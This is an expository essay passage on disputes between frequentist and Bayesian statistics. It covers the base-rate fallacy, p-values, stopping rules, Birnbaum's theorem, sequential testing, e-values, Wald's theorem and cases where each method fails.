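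The philosopher Colin Howson argued in 1997 that significance testing commits this fallacy by design. A healthy person has only a 0.05 probability of testing positive, so after a positive result the tester rejects "healthy" and believes something that is very probably false. Dethier replies in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2025) that no frequentist authority recommends a significance test here. Fisher wrote that some data allow an inference by Bayes' theorem and others call for a test of significance. Pearson recalled that he and Neyman had left prior information out of their tests because scientists could so rarely put sure numbers on it. The disease's frequency in the population is known, so a frequentist should use that frequency, as with the factory's eleven machines.

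The American philosopher Peter Achinstein argued that even if frequentists avoid the fallacy, the example shows that error rates differ from posterior probabilities, and that people want posterior probabilities. Dethier calls the last claim an assumption that nobody has defended. Many philosophers think that people want knowledge, and that a belief counts as knowledge only if it responds to the truth.

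Suppose John throws away his lottery ticket whenever the organisers have sold more than 10,000. He is almost certainly right that it lost. But the number of tickets sold is the same whether his ticket won or lost, so his rule can't distinguish a winning ticket from a losing one. This is why its two error rates always add up to 1, as they would if he decided by tossing a coin. The example is a good argument that error rates measure something worth having. They still aren't sufficient, and Dethier doesn't claim they are. The factory inspector's test does distinguish between his hypotheses, but he still needed the 1/11 to judge his box.

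Mayo has turned the example against the Bayesians. Isaac lives in a poor town where one student in 1,000 is ready for college, and he passes a readiness test that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. A Bayesian who takes the town's rate as the prior gives him a probability of 0.019 of being ready, so taking the test was almost pointless. Dethier finds this troubling, especially in the United States, where a person's address often indicates their race. But a Bayesian can reply that the town's rate is poor information about Isaac and use another prior. Those who treat statistics as a branch of logic also don't blame logic for bad premises. Dethier concludes that philosophers should drop the base-rate charge and that Mayo's example won't persuade anyone either.

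### The dispute over p-values since 2016

The charge is stronger against the people who read p-values than against the theory behind them. Suppose scientists test 1,000 possible effects, of which 100 are real, at a type I error rate of 0.05 and with 80 per cent power. On average, they will get significant results for 80 of the real effects and 45 of the others, so 36 per cent of their significant results will be false positives. A frequentist can accept this calculation, though nobody knows the true share of real effects in any field.

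Worries of this kind led the American Statistical Association to publish a statement on p-values in March 2016. The association said that a p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a stated model, but doesn't measure the probability that a hypothesis is true or the size of an effect. It also said that a p-value by itself isn't a good measure of evidence, and that scientists shouldn't base conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. It mentioned confidence intervals and Bayesian methods as possible supplements. A month earlier, the American statistician Andrew Gelman had made a similar argument in *The notorious N.H.S.T. presents mo p-values mo problems* (2016). He thought that a p-value of 0.00001 tells people something about how badly a model fits, but that p-values can't be used to compare the fit of two models or two sets of data.

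Statisticians agreed much less about what to do next. In 2017 a group of 72 researchers proposed lowering the threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. In the example above, this would reduce the studies' power to about 50 per cent, so they would find about 50 real effects and 4 or 5 false ones. The share of findings that are false would fall from 36 to about 8 per cent, but the studies would miss 30 more real effects. Critics answered that scientists should justify a threshold for each study, as Neyman had wanted.

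In 2019 an editorial in the Association's journal *The American Statistician* urged scientists to stop saying "statistically significant", and more than 800 people signed a comment in *Nature* that called for the same. Some readers took the editorial for the Association's policy, so its president appointed a task force, which reported in 2021 that p-values and significance tests, properly applied and interpreted, are important tools that scientists should not abandon. Jaynes would have agreed with the warnings of 2016, but they don't depend on his view of probability.

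### Berger's attempt at a treaty

The American statistician James Berger asked in 2003 whether Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman could have agreed on a test. He took from Fisher the idea that evidence comes in degrees, from Neyman the demand for a real error rate, and from Jeffreys the posterior probability calculated from even prior odds. Conditioning links these ideas, and it also removed most of the disagreement about intervals.

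Suppose a scientist makes one measurement with a typical error of 1 to decide whether a quantity is 0 or 3. The obvious rule is to reject 0 if the measurement exceeds 1.5, which gives an error rate of 0.067 whether the true value is 0 or 3. The scientist would reject 0 and report the same error rate for a measurement of 1.6 as for one of 4, although 4 is much stronger evidence against 0. Fisher objected to treating 59 and 70 heads alike for the same reason.

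Berger's method considers only repetitions with evidence of the same strength. A measurement of 2 favours the value 3 exactly as strongly as a measurement of 1 favours the value 0. If the true value is 0, measurements near 1 come up about 4.5 times as often as measurements near 2, so the rule wrongly rejects 0 in 18 per cent of the repetitions that give one or the other. With even prior odds, the Bayesian posterior probability of 0 after a measurement of 2 is also 0.18, because the two calculations use the same ratio. The error rate and the posterior probability are both 0.43 for a measurement of 1.6 and both 0.0006 for 4.

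The p-value for a measurement of 2 is 0.023, so the agreed number is eight times as large. To agree on it, Fisher would have had to give up reporting the p-value, and Neyman would have had to give up reporting the error rate fixed before the experiment. Mayo has objected that Berger's numbers aren't error rates in Neyman's sense. They do match the long-run frequency of errors when the hypothesis and its rival each specify a single value. When the rival covers many values, the method has to average over them with a prior, and the result again depends on the prior's width. For the 10,000 measurements with p = 0.05, the unit-information prior leads Berger's test to accept zero with a reported error probability of 0.06, while the prior with a spread of 0.017 leads it to reject zero with a reported error probability of 0.32.

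## Whether the reason for stopping an experiment matters

In an example Jaynes made up in 1990, two medical researchers test the same treatment in different hospitals. One decides beforehand to stop after 100 patients, because that is all he can afford. The other has staked his reputation on the treatment and won't stop until the data indicate a cure rate definitely above 60 per cent, however many patients that takes. Both stop after 100 patients with 70 cures, and neither has falsified anything. Jaynes asked whether anyone should draw different conclusions from the two experiments.

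To a frequentist, the reason for stopping matters because a p-value depends on which results might have occurred, and these differ between the two hospitals. The first researcher planned for exactly 100 patients, while the second might have stopped after 80 or 3,000. Jaynes thought it absurd for a conclusion to depend on "the private thoughts that went through the experimenter's mind". He imagined a dozen physicists who agree to end a joint experiment, each for a private reason, and said that frequentist principles would require them to publish a dozen different conclusions.

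A frequentist can answer the physics example. Error rates depend on the rule that actually ended the experiment, which was the group's agreement. A private reason that had no effect isn't part of that rule. But the example does expose a weakness. If an experimenter had no definite stopping rule and can't say when she would otherwise have stopped, her p-value has no definite value.

### Nine heads and three tails

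Suppose someone tosses a coin, gets 9 heads and 3 tails, and wants to know whether the coin favours heads. If she had planned to toss it 12 times, the results at least as extreme as hers are 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads. A fair coin gives one of these with probability 299/4,096, or 0.073. If she had planned to keep tossing until the third tail, the results at least as extreme are those that take 12 or more tosses. That happens when the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, which for a fair coin has probability 67/2,048, or 0.033. At the 5 per cent level, she rejects fairness only under the second plan.

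Let θ be the coin's probability of heads. Any sequence of 9 heads and 3 tails has probability θ⁹(1 − θ)³. There are 220 such sequences, but only 55 end in a tail, as the second plan requires. The likelihoods under the two plans are therefore 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ and 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³. The first is four times the second at every value of θ, and this constant factor cancels in Bayes' theorem. With a uniform prior, the probability that the coin doesn't favour heads is 0.046 under either plan.

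The *likelihood principle* makes this a general rule. As Savage described it, results from two experiments support the same conclusions about an unknown quantity if the likelihood of one result is a constant multiple of the likelihood of the other. P-values, error rates and the coverage of confidence intervals violate the principle because they depend on results that didn't occur.

Some Bayesian methods also violate the likelihood principle. Jeffreys's general rule calculates a prior from the sampling distribution, so the prior changes with the stopping plan. For the coin, it gives a probability of 0.039 that heads isn't favoured if the plan was 12 tosses, and 0.025 if the plan was to stop at the third tail. Jaynes's prior for a success rate, 1/(θ(1 − θ)), doesn't depend on the experiment, so it gives 0.033 under both plans. This happens to equal the p-value for stopping at the third tail.

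### Birnbaum's theorem

In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that frequentists are committed to the likelihood principle, because it follows from two principles that most of them accept.

One is the *conditionality principle*, which the English statistician David Cox had defended in 1958. Suppose a chemist tosses a coin to choose between a good balance, with a typical error of 1 gram, and a poor one, with a typical error of 10 grams. If she uses the good balance, she should report an error of 1 gram, and the balance she might have used is irrelevant. The other is the *sufficiency principle*, which says that two results of one experiment support the same conclusion if they give the same value of a sufficient statistic.

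The two plans for the coin illustrate Birnbaum's argument. If a second, fair coin decides which plan the experimenter uses, and the outcome is 9 heads and 3 tails, the probability that it came from the 12-toss plan is 220/(220 + 55), or 0.8, whatever θ is. Learning which plan she used therefore gives no information about θ, so the count of heads and tails is sufficient. By the sufficiency principle, the conclusion must be the same whichever plan the second coin picked. By the conditionality principle, it must also be the same as if that plan had been the only one. So 9 heads and 3 tails support the same conclusion under both plans, even without a second coin.

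Mayo (2013), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, denies that this follows. She argues that applying sufficiency to the combined experiment means using its sampling distribution, which gives a p-value of 0.053 for either plan, the average of 0.073 and 0.033. Conditionality then requires replacing this average with the p-value for the plan actually used, 0.073 or 0.033. No step makes these two values equal, so she concludes that a frequentist can accept both principles and still reject the likelihood principle.

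Other statisticians disagreed about whether she had found a flaw. Bjørnstad (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, thought her critique clarified nothing new. Another commentator, in a *Discussion* with the same title (2014), accepted her reasoning but added that Bayesians with proper priors don't need Birnbaum's theorem, because they get a form of the likelihood principle directly from conditional probability.

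Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, trace the disagreement to two versions of the sufficiency principle. Birnbaum's version applies to the conclusion a person draws, while Mayo's applies to the number a method produces, which the person may then decide not to use. Under Birnbaum's version, someone who would report 0.073 after one plan and 0.033 after the other breaks the sufficiency principle in the combined experiment, and Birnbaum's proof works.

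Peña and Berger seem to be right about the proof, but a frequentist can still reject Birnbaum's version of sufficiency. She has to say that although the plan carries no information about θ, it affects what she should conclude about θ because it affects how often her method goes wrong. By 1969 Birnbaum himself had rejected the likelihood principle because he saw no way to use it to control the probability of misleading conclusions.

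### Looking at the data again and again

Medical trials show why frequentists worry about stopping rules. Patients join over several years, and doctors don't want to keep giving some of them the worse treatment. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials. Thirty-three had analysed the results during the trial, and of the 38 who answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it.

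Each analysis is another chance to find a difference by luck. In Pocock's figures below, the middle column gives the probability that at least one analysis shows a significant difference at the 5 per cent level when two treatments are equally good. The last column gives the stricter level needed at each analysis to keep this probability at 0.05.

| Number of looks | False rejection rate, testing at 0.05 each time | Level needed at each look |
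|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.0075 |

The false-positive rate is 0.32 for 50 looks and 0.53 for 1,000, and it approaches 1 as the looks continue without limit. Skovlund (1998) also got about 0.14 for five looks by simulating 10,000 trials in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* reproduces 1969 figures from Peter Armitage and colleagues, who found 0.194 for 10 looks and 0.320 for 50. Those figures are for measurements that follow a bell curve. With yes-or-no outcomes, the rate after 10 pairs of patients is only 0.055, partly because the first few pairs can't produce a significant result.

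Pocock illustrated his method with data from a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. Tumours shrank in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other, which gives a p-value of 0.039. This is significant at the 5 per cent level if the researchers look at the data only once, but not if it is the result at the last of five planned looks, because Pocock's limit is then 0.0158. He called the result interesting but inconclusive.

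Another frequentist rule reverses his verdict. The American statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed very strict limits for the early looks and looser ones later. For five looks, Skovlund gives their limits as 0.000005 at the first and 0.0417 at the last, so 0.039 is significant at the last look. Both rules have an overall error rate of 5 per cent, yet they lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. A frequentist can answer that the organisers must choose one rule before the trial, and that either rule then keeps the error rate at 5 per cent. That answer may not satisfy a doctor who wants to know how strongly the results from these 126 patients favour the second combination.

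### Whether a zealot can prove something false

Jaynes thought these worries were misplaced. Following Savage, he said that nobody can reach an "appreciably false" conclusion by deliberately sampling until the data support it. With 70 cures in 100 patients, most statisticians would estimate the cure rate at 70 per cent, give or take 5. If the true rate were 50 per cent, he argued, an honest zealot would have an extremely small chance of getting such data, however long he sampled.

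A bet confirms this. A gambler starts with £1, and his money is multiplied by 1.4 each time a patient is cured and by 0.6 each time one isn't. If the true cure rate is 50 per cent, the two factors average 1 and the game is fair. In a fair game without debts, his chance of ever reaching £k is at most 1/k, because otherwise he could stop there and make a profit on average. His money always equals the likelihood of a 70 per cent cure rate divided by the likelihood of a 50 per cent one. After 70 cures in 100 patients he has £3,745, and he has even more at any later point where at least 70 per cent have been cured. So if the true rate is 50 per cent, the zealot's chance of ever reporting 70 per cent from 100 or more patients is below 1 in 3,700.

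The same argument applies to any Bayes factor against a hypothesis that gives every result a definite probability. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches k is at most 1/k, whatever the stopping rule. The alternative can be a single value, or many values weighted by a prior that adds up to 1, as long as the researcher fixes the value or the prior in advance.

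But the zealot in Jaynes's example wanted to show that the rate was definitely greater than 60 per cent. Suppose the true rate is exactly 60 per cent, and he takes "definitely" to mean that the observed rate is two standard errors higher. He is certain to succeed if he continues long enough, because chance will eventually push the observed rate above the true rate by any fixed number of standard errors. The average wait is infinite, and the longer he waits, the smaller the error in his estimate. If he stopped after 10,000 patients, two standard errors would be only 1 percentage point, so he would report a rate of 61 per cent. Jaynes is right that the estimate can't be far from the truth after a long wait. But a health service that wants to know whether the treatment beats an existing one with a 60 per cent cure rate could still get the wrong answer.

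### Intervals that are sure to miss

Stopping only when the result looks significant can also mislead a Bayesian with a flat prior, as Armitage pointed out to Savage in 1962. Mayo gives an example in which a researcher takes measurements until their average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and stops at the 169th. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, the average is about 0.15. A researcher who had planned 169 measurements would report a p-value of 0.05. By Pocock's figures, a researcher who tested after every measurement had roughly a 40% chance of getting a significant result by then, even if the true value was zero.

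The flat-prior Bayesian ignores the stopping plan and reports a 95 per cent credible interval from just above 0 to 0.30. If the true value is zero and she always samples until her interval excludes zero, every interval she reports will be wrong. But each will miss zero by very little, and by less the longer she samples.

A Bayesian has two replies. The first is that a smooth prior gives no probability to the value being exactly zero. If the prior is proper and true values are distributed according to it, 95 per cent of her intervals will contain the truth, whatever her stopping rule. The second, which the American statistician Jerome Cornfield made in 1966, is that anyone who worries about wrongly rejecting zero must think zero might be true, and should give it a lump of prior probability, as Jeffreys did. With the unit-information prior for the alternative, the 169 measurements favour zero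 by 1.9 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 against zero at that point would require an average about 3.35 standard errors from zero. If zero is true, the chance of ever reaching such odds is at most 1 in 20.

In 1996 Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld set out conditions under which nobody can reason to a foregone conclusion. They relied on the rule that Friedman and Shimony had used against maximum entropy, that a present probability must equal the expected average of the later ones. Under this rule, a person who now gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.1 must think there is at most a 1 in 9 chance that her probability will ever reach 0.9.

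This protects her only by her own standards. An onlooker who accepts her model but is sure that the true value is zero can foresee that her interval will eventually exclude zero. The result also requires Kolmogorov's rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities, and it can fail for improper priors. Jaynes's policy of starting with a finite range restores the protection, because a flat prior over a finite range is proper, but the onlooker can still foresee that the interval will exclude zero.

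### Mayo's reply to the Bayes factor

Some Bayesians want to keep the likelihood principle and also take error rates seriously. In 2023, Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers proposed a Bayesian version of severe testing, in which data are evidence for a claim if the Bayes factor for it is high enough and the experiment had only a low probability of giving misleading evidence for it. Mayo, in *Severe Testing* (2025), objects that the second condition conflicts with the likelihood principle, which makes it irrelevant once the data are in because all the evidence is in the Bayes factor. She recommends that researchers who use Bayes factors also report how severely their claims have been tested.

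Mayo also argues that the 1/k limit gives little protection in practice, because it assumes that the researcher chose the hypotheses in advance. If he instead compares zero with whichever value fits the data best, and the average is z standard errors from zero, the likelihood ratio is e^(z²/2), which reaches 20 when z is 2.45. A zealot who keeps collecting data is certain to reach that ratio eventually, even if zero is true. This objection to choosing the alternative afterwards is sound. Mayo also thinks the limit fails for an alternative that covers many values, but it holds if the researcher fixes the weights on those values beforehand and tests a single value such as zero.

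Mayo's example is a drug trial that finds no benefit overall. The researcher then searches the patients by age, sex, employment and medical condition until he finds a group that did better on the drug. The data may be much more probable if the drug helps that group than if it helps nobody. A Bayesian can answer that the hypothesis of a benefit limited to that group deserves a low prior. Mayo replies that the problem is the search, not the hypothesis's plausibility, because the search would probably have found some such group even if the drug did nothing.

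The Bayesian's best answer is the one Jaynes gave for the sure-thing hypothesis. If there are 100 possible groups and the researcher has no reason to favour any of them, each gets a hundredth of the prior probability that the drug helps just one group. This accounts for the search only if readers know it took place, so Bayesians have as much reason as frequentists to want researchers to publish their plans and report every comparison. Regulators already combine the two approaches by using simulations to check how often a Bayesian trial that allows early stopping would wrongly declare a drug effective.

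### Tests that allow looking at any time

Pocock's method requires the organisers to decide in advance how many times they will look. This is awkward for companies that run *AB tests*, which show two versions of a web page to different visitors and may continue indefinitely. Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024), in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, propose requiring a significant result at several looks, which allows a less strict significance level at each one.

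A case with ten looks at the data shows why this works. If each look has a 0.025 chance of a false alarm, the average number of false alarms is 0.25, so the chance of five or more can't exceed 0.05. A researcher who requires significance at five of the ten looks can therefore test at 0.025 each time, whereas one who stops at the first significant result must test at 0.0106 to stay within the same 0.05 limit.

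A more general method uses the gambler's fair game. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the 1/k limit for such games in 1939, and since about 2019 statisticians, including Glenn Shafer, have built a theory of testing on this result. An *e-value* is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. The gambler's money is an e-value at every point in the game. A researcher who bets against the hypothesis in this way and rejects it once his money reaches £20 has a type I error rate of at most 0.05, however often he checks the data and whenever he stops. He can also carry his money over from one experiment to the next.

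The same bet on the coin, with heads in place of cures, turns £1 into £4.46 after 9 heads and 3 tails, whether the plan was to toss 12 times or to stop at the third tail. So a method can ignore the reason for stopping, as Jaynes wanted, and still guarantee an error rate, as Neyman wanted.

Someone who knows that he will toss exactly 100 times and look once gets more power from the ordinary test than from a bet with this guarantee. For example, the usual one-sided test counts 59 heads in 100 tosses as significant, but the bet on a 0.7 chance of heads would have shrunk £1 to £0.34, and even the best fixed bet, chosen with hindsight, would have turned it into only £5.10.

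The researcher also has to choose his bets, which is much like choosing a prior for the alternative. A bad choice makes a biased coin harder to detect but doesn't raise his type I error rate. The method is harder to use when the tested hypothesis leaves something unspecified, such as the background rate of a detector. An ordinary Bayes factor then keeps the 1/k limit only on average over the prior for the background, but a frequentist wants the limit to hold for every possible background.

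## How the two kinds of method have performed

Jaynes thought that results had settled the dispute. In his 1995 preface, he wrote that the superiority of Bayesian methods was "a thoroughly demonstrated fact" in a hundred areas, and that it is harder to argue with a computer printout than with a philosophy.

The usual way to test this claim is to apply a frequentist measure, the average distance between an estimate and the truth over many repetitions. In his 1990 paper, Jaynes considered this a lesser question but expected Bayesians to win anyway, because a method that is better in every case must be better in the long run. His example was the detector whose average rate is irrelevant once the two-minute total is known. Using the total cuts the typical error in estimating the first minute's count from about 3.2 clicks to about 2.2. But a frequentist who knew the total would use it too, so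 a fair comparison has to give both sides the same data.

### Where the methods agree

With plenty of data, the two schools usually give the same answer. The *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* applies when the model is correct and smooth and has a fixed number of parameters, and the prior does not rule out values near the truth. As data accumulate, the posterior then approaches a bell curve centred on the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. The curve's spread matches the frequentist standard error, so a 95 per cent credible interval also has about 95 per cent coverage.

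The table shows this for a coin that lands heads 59 per cent of the time. The last column uses the prior for a nearly fair coin, proportional to p⁵⁰⁰(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰.

| Tosses | Frequentist estimate | Bayesian, uniform prior | Bayesian, strong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.590 ± 0.049 | 0.588 | 0.508 |
| 10,000 | 0.5900 ± 0.0049 | 0.5900 | 0.5818 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.59000 ± 0.00049 | 0.59000 | 0.58991 |

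After 10,000 tosses, the strong prior still pulls the estimate 1.7 standard errors away from the observed frequency. The theorem guarantees eventual agreement, but not how soon it will come. In *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Approaches to Scientific Modeling and Inference in Economics* (1999), Zellner, an American econometrician and leading Bayesian, writes that Jeffreys saw this agreement as a Bayesian justification of maximum likelihood.

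Flat priors also give the standard frequentist answers in many small problems, such as the chemist's 70 grams. But the two approaches can differ greatly. The statistician Donald Fraser found that how often Bayesian statements are true in repeated use depends critically on whether the model is linear, and that the Bayesian answer can be seriously misleading when it is not.

A Bayesian method with a flat prior can give a badly wrong answer, as in this example adapted from one that the American statistician Charles Stein published in 1959. Suppose 100 quantities are each either +1 or −1, and a scientist who doesn't know this measures each one once with a typical error of 1. She wants the sum of their squares, which is 100. The squares of her measurements add up to about 200, because the errors contribute about 100. A frequentist subtracts 100 and gets about the right answer. A Bayesian with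 a flat prior on each quantity adds 100, because she is still uncertain by about 1 about each of them, and gets about 300, give or take 32.

Each flat prior looks harmless alone, but together they imply near-certainty that the sum of squares is enormous. A better prior treats the 100 quantities as members of a population whose spread the Bayesian estimates from the data. With that prior, her estimate of the sum of squares is also about 100.

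### Wald's theorem

In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed a general theory of statistical decisions. He judged a method by its average loss over repeated samples, calculated separately for each possible true state of the world.

Suppose the tea-taster tries only two cups, and she either guesses or has a 3/4 chance of being right on each. An experimenter needs a rule for how many cups she must get right to be credited with the ability. The last column of the table gives the prior probabilities of ability for which a Bayesian who considers both errors equally bad would use each rule.

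| Results that count as ability | Error rate if she guesses | Error rate if she is able | Prior for ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | below 0.31 |
| Two right | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.57 |
| One or two right | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| Any | 1 | 0 | above 0.80 |
| None right or two right | 0.50 | 0.38 | no prior |

No Bayesian would use the last rule, and the experimenter can improve on it by tossing a fair coin to choose between "two right" and "one or two right", which gives error rates of 0.50 and 0.25. The three other possible rules are worse still. Wald's *complete class theorem* generalises this result. A method is admissible if no other method does at least as well in every case and better in some. Under certain mathematical conditions, every admissible method is one that a Bayesian would use with some prior, or a limit of such methods.

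In his 1968 paper on priors, Jaynes pointed out that Wald had set out to avoid the supposed mistakes of Bayes and Laplace. He concluded from Wald's work that Bayes' theorem is the only consistent way to use information in a decision. Wald's theorem shows only that a good method performs like a Bayesian one for some prior, not that its user must believe that prior. It doesn't favour Bayesians over Neyman and Pearson either, since "two right" is also their most powerful test with a type I error rate of 0.25. An admissible method can even be useless, like the constant estimate of 0.3 for a coin.

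The theory also led to a result that was awkward for both sides. In 1956 Stein proved that using each measurement as its own estimate is inadmissible for three or more averages, judged by total squared error. That method was both the standard frequentist estimate and the flat-prior Bayesian one. Pulling all the estimates towards a common value gives a lower expected total squared error whatever the true averages are. For the 100 quantities above, it cuts the total from about 100 to about 52. Stein's result is an exception to Jaynes's 1990 claim that Bayesian estimates with noninformative priors are usually optimal by frequentist criteria.

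A Bayesian who treats the quantities as members of one population does this automatically. Zellner reported that the technique had greatly improved forecasts of countries' growth rates and of stock returns. The improvement fits Jaynes's general view, although the fault in the flat prior was found with a frequentist criterion.

### Contests by computer

In the mid-1960s Zellner and Hodson Thornber, both at the University of Chicago, compared the two kinds of method. They generated artificial data from known parameters and measured how far each method's estimates were from the true values. Thornber used series in which each value depends partly on the one before. Zellner used simultaneous equations, like those that describe supply and demand. The Bayesian estimates did better in both studies.

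Jaynes cited these results in 1976 but remarked that such a contest can only confirm a theorem. To make the contest fair, the organisers have to decide how often each true value comes up and how to score the errors. These decisions supply a prior and a loss function, and the theorem is that Bayesian estimates based on them have the lowest possible average loss.

Suppose a programmer picks each coin's probability of heads uniformly at random between 0 and 1, simulates ten tosses, and estimates the probability from them. The average squared error is 0.0167 for the observed frequency and 0.0139, the lowest any method can achieve, for the Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior. If every coin instead has a 0.95 chance of heads, the errors are 0.0048 for the frequency and 0.0089 for the same Bayesian estimate. The Bayesian estimate has the smaller error only when the true probability is between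 about 0.14 and 0.86. Which method does better in a simulation therefore depends on the probabilities the programmer picks, and the simulation can't show which probabilities scientists will encounter.

Tests on real events avoid this problem. Zellner and his colleagues forecast whether the economic growth of 18 industrialised countries would turn up or down between 1974 and 1995. They calculated the probability of a downturn and, when the two possible mistakes were equally serious, predicted a downturn if this probability exceeded 1/2. They called about 71 per cent of 211 turning points correctly. This beat tossing a coin, always predicting the better outcome, always predicting the worse one, and assuming a fixed four-year cycle, but these are weak benchmarks. The result shows that the Bayesian method works, but it doesn't show that the method outperforms a good frequentist forecast.

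### Weak signals

Jaynes's favourite practical success was the signal analysis that Bretthorst published as a book in 1988. In nuclear magnetic resonance, atomic nuclei in a magnetic field give off a fading radio signal whose frequencies help identify a substance. Chemists usually find these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which turns the signal into a graph with a peak at each frequency. If the recording lasts one second, each peak is about 1 hertz wide, and peaks closer together than that tend to merge.

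Bretthorst instead modelled the signal as a sum of fading sine waves plus noise and calculated the posterior for the frequencies. For one steady wave whose height equals the typical size of the noise, sampled 1,000 times in one second, the posterior uncertainty in the frequency is about 0.025 hertz, one fortieth of the width of the Fourier peak.

The comparison overstates the Bayesian method's advantage, because the width of a peak isn't the uncertainty in its position. A frequentist who fits the same sine wave by least squares also gets an uncertainty of 0.025 hertz. Most of the gain came from modeling the signal, which either school can do. Jaynes also praised the Bayesian method for reducing computation. Two fading waves have nine unknowns: two frequencies, two decay rates, two heights, two phases and the noise level. Bretthorst integrated out the last five, so the computer had to search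 over only four. Least squares has a similar shortcut, which Gene Golub and Victor Pereyra published in 1973.

The Bayesian advantage is clearer when data are few and the errors are complicated. Loredo (1990), in *From Laplace to Supernova SN 1987A*, applied Bayesian methods to the neutrinos from a star that exploded in a neighbouring galaxy in 1987. Three detectors had recorded about two dozen of these neutrinos, each with an uncertain energy, and some of the events may have come from background radiation.

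A Bayesian can allow for both possible origins of each event, weighted by their probabilities, and then sum over the unknown energies. Loredo and Donald Lamb's full analysis, published in 2002, gave a 95 per cent probability that the neutrino's mass was below 5.7 electronvolts. Laboratory experiments have since put it below half an electronvolt, so the mass does lie below their limit. With so few events, frequentist formulas that rely on large samples are unreliable, but the prior also has more influence on the Bayesian result.

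### When more data don't help

Statisticians call a method *consistent* if its estimates approach the truth as data accumulate. In 1948 Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed that maximum likelihood can be inconsistent when the number of unknowns grows with the data. Suppose a chemist estimates the typical error of her balance, which is 1 gram, by weighing each of many samples twice. Each sample's true mass is also unknown. As she weighs more samples, the maximum likelihood estimate of the error approaches 0.71 grams, because the two readings, taken together, lie closer to their own average than to the true mass.

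A Bayesian who uses flat priors for the masses and Jaynes's 1/σ prior for the balance estimates 1 gram, but one who follows Jeffreys's general rule for priors estimates 0.71 grams. Frequentists correct their estimate by using only the difference between the two readings of each sample. Zellner recommended assuming that the unknown masses come from a common distribution, which works for both schools.

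In 1986 Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, another American statistician, found a more troubling case. A scientist wants to estimate the centre of a set of measurements and knows only that their errors are symmetric, so she needs a prior over all symmetric error distributions. Diaconis and Freedman used a popular one, the Dirichlet process, built around a Cauchy distribution.

For some true error distributions, the posterior never settles on the centre, because the calculation in effect treats the errors as Cauchy whatever their actual pattern. If half the errors are close to +3 and half close to −3, the posterior concentrates about 2.8 above or below the true centre, and can switch between the two as data arrive. The simple average of the measurements would approach the true centre, as would the Bayesian method if its prior were built around a bell curve.

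Jaynes would probably have blamed the jump to an infinite set of possibilities, with some justification. The Dirichlet process assumes that errors fall on a list of separate values, which nobody believes about a continuous measurement. A prior that gives enough probability to distributions close to the true one avoids the failure. But this condition is hard to check when the unknown is a whole curve, and competent statisticians considered the faulty prior reasonable. The Bayesian gets no warning of the failure, because under her prior she is certain to reach the truth.

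### A survey with 10³⁰ kinds of people

James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published another difficult case in 1997. In a simplified version, a health agency draws 10,000 people at random to estimate how common an illness is. It knows 100 yes-or-no facts about each person, which makes about 10³⁰ possible profiles. It can't test everyone, so it divides the profiles into two halves and tests people in the first half with probability 0.9 and people in the second with probability 0.1. Suppose the illness affects 10 per cent of people in the first half and 50 per cent in the second, so 30 per cent overall.

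On average, the agency tests 4,500 people from the first half and finds 450 ill, and tests 500 from the second half and finds 250 ill. A frequentist can count each case as 1 divided by the probability of testing that person. This gives 450/0.9 + 250/0.1 = 3,000 cases among 10,000 people, or 30 per cent, give or take 1.6 percentage points. The estimate doesn't require any assumption about how illness relates to the profiles.

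The known testing probabilities cancel out of the Bayesian's likelihood. If she gives the illness rate of each profile its own independent uniform prior, she is certain before the survey that the average rate is 50 per cent, because it is the average of 10³⁰ independent values. Her 5,000 tests cover at most 5,000 profiles, so she remains certain. If she instead assumes that all profiles have the same unknown rate, her estimate is 14 per cent.

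A follower of Jaynes can reply that she has broken his requirement to use all the relevant evidence. People the agency tests less often may also differ in health, so her prior should allow for a connection between testing and health. If she gives each half its own rate, she gets 30 per cent, give or take 1.1, which is better than the frequentist's estimate.

This is a good reply, but the Bayesian has to realise that she must build her prior around probabilities that her likelihood doesn't contain. Building such a prior well also becomes harder when there are many different testing probabilities. The frequentist gets a guarantee without thinking about any of this.

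The same frequentist recipe can also give absurd estimates. In a story Basu told in 1971, a circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but will weigh only one. His statistician insists on a random choice, so they agree to pick Sambo, an elephant of average size, with probability 99/100, and each of the others with probability 1/4,900. They pick Sambo, and the recipe multiplies his weight by 100/99, which gives an estimate for all 50 elephants barely above the weight of one. If they had picked the enormous Jumbo, it would have multiplied his weight by 4,900. The estimates average out to the true total over all possible picks, but every one of them is wildly wrong.

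### Certain of the wrong model

Suppose a statistician considers only two hypotheses, that a coin has a 0.4 chance of heads and that it has a 0.6 chance. The coin is fair, and 10,000 tosses give 5,050 heads. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. There are 100 more heads than tails, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. A fair coin gives an imbalance at least this large in about a third of such runs. She is now practically certain that the chance of heads is 0.6, which is false, and another 10,000 tosses could make her just as certain that it is 0.4.

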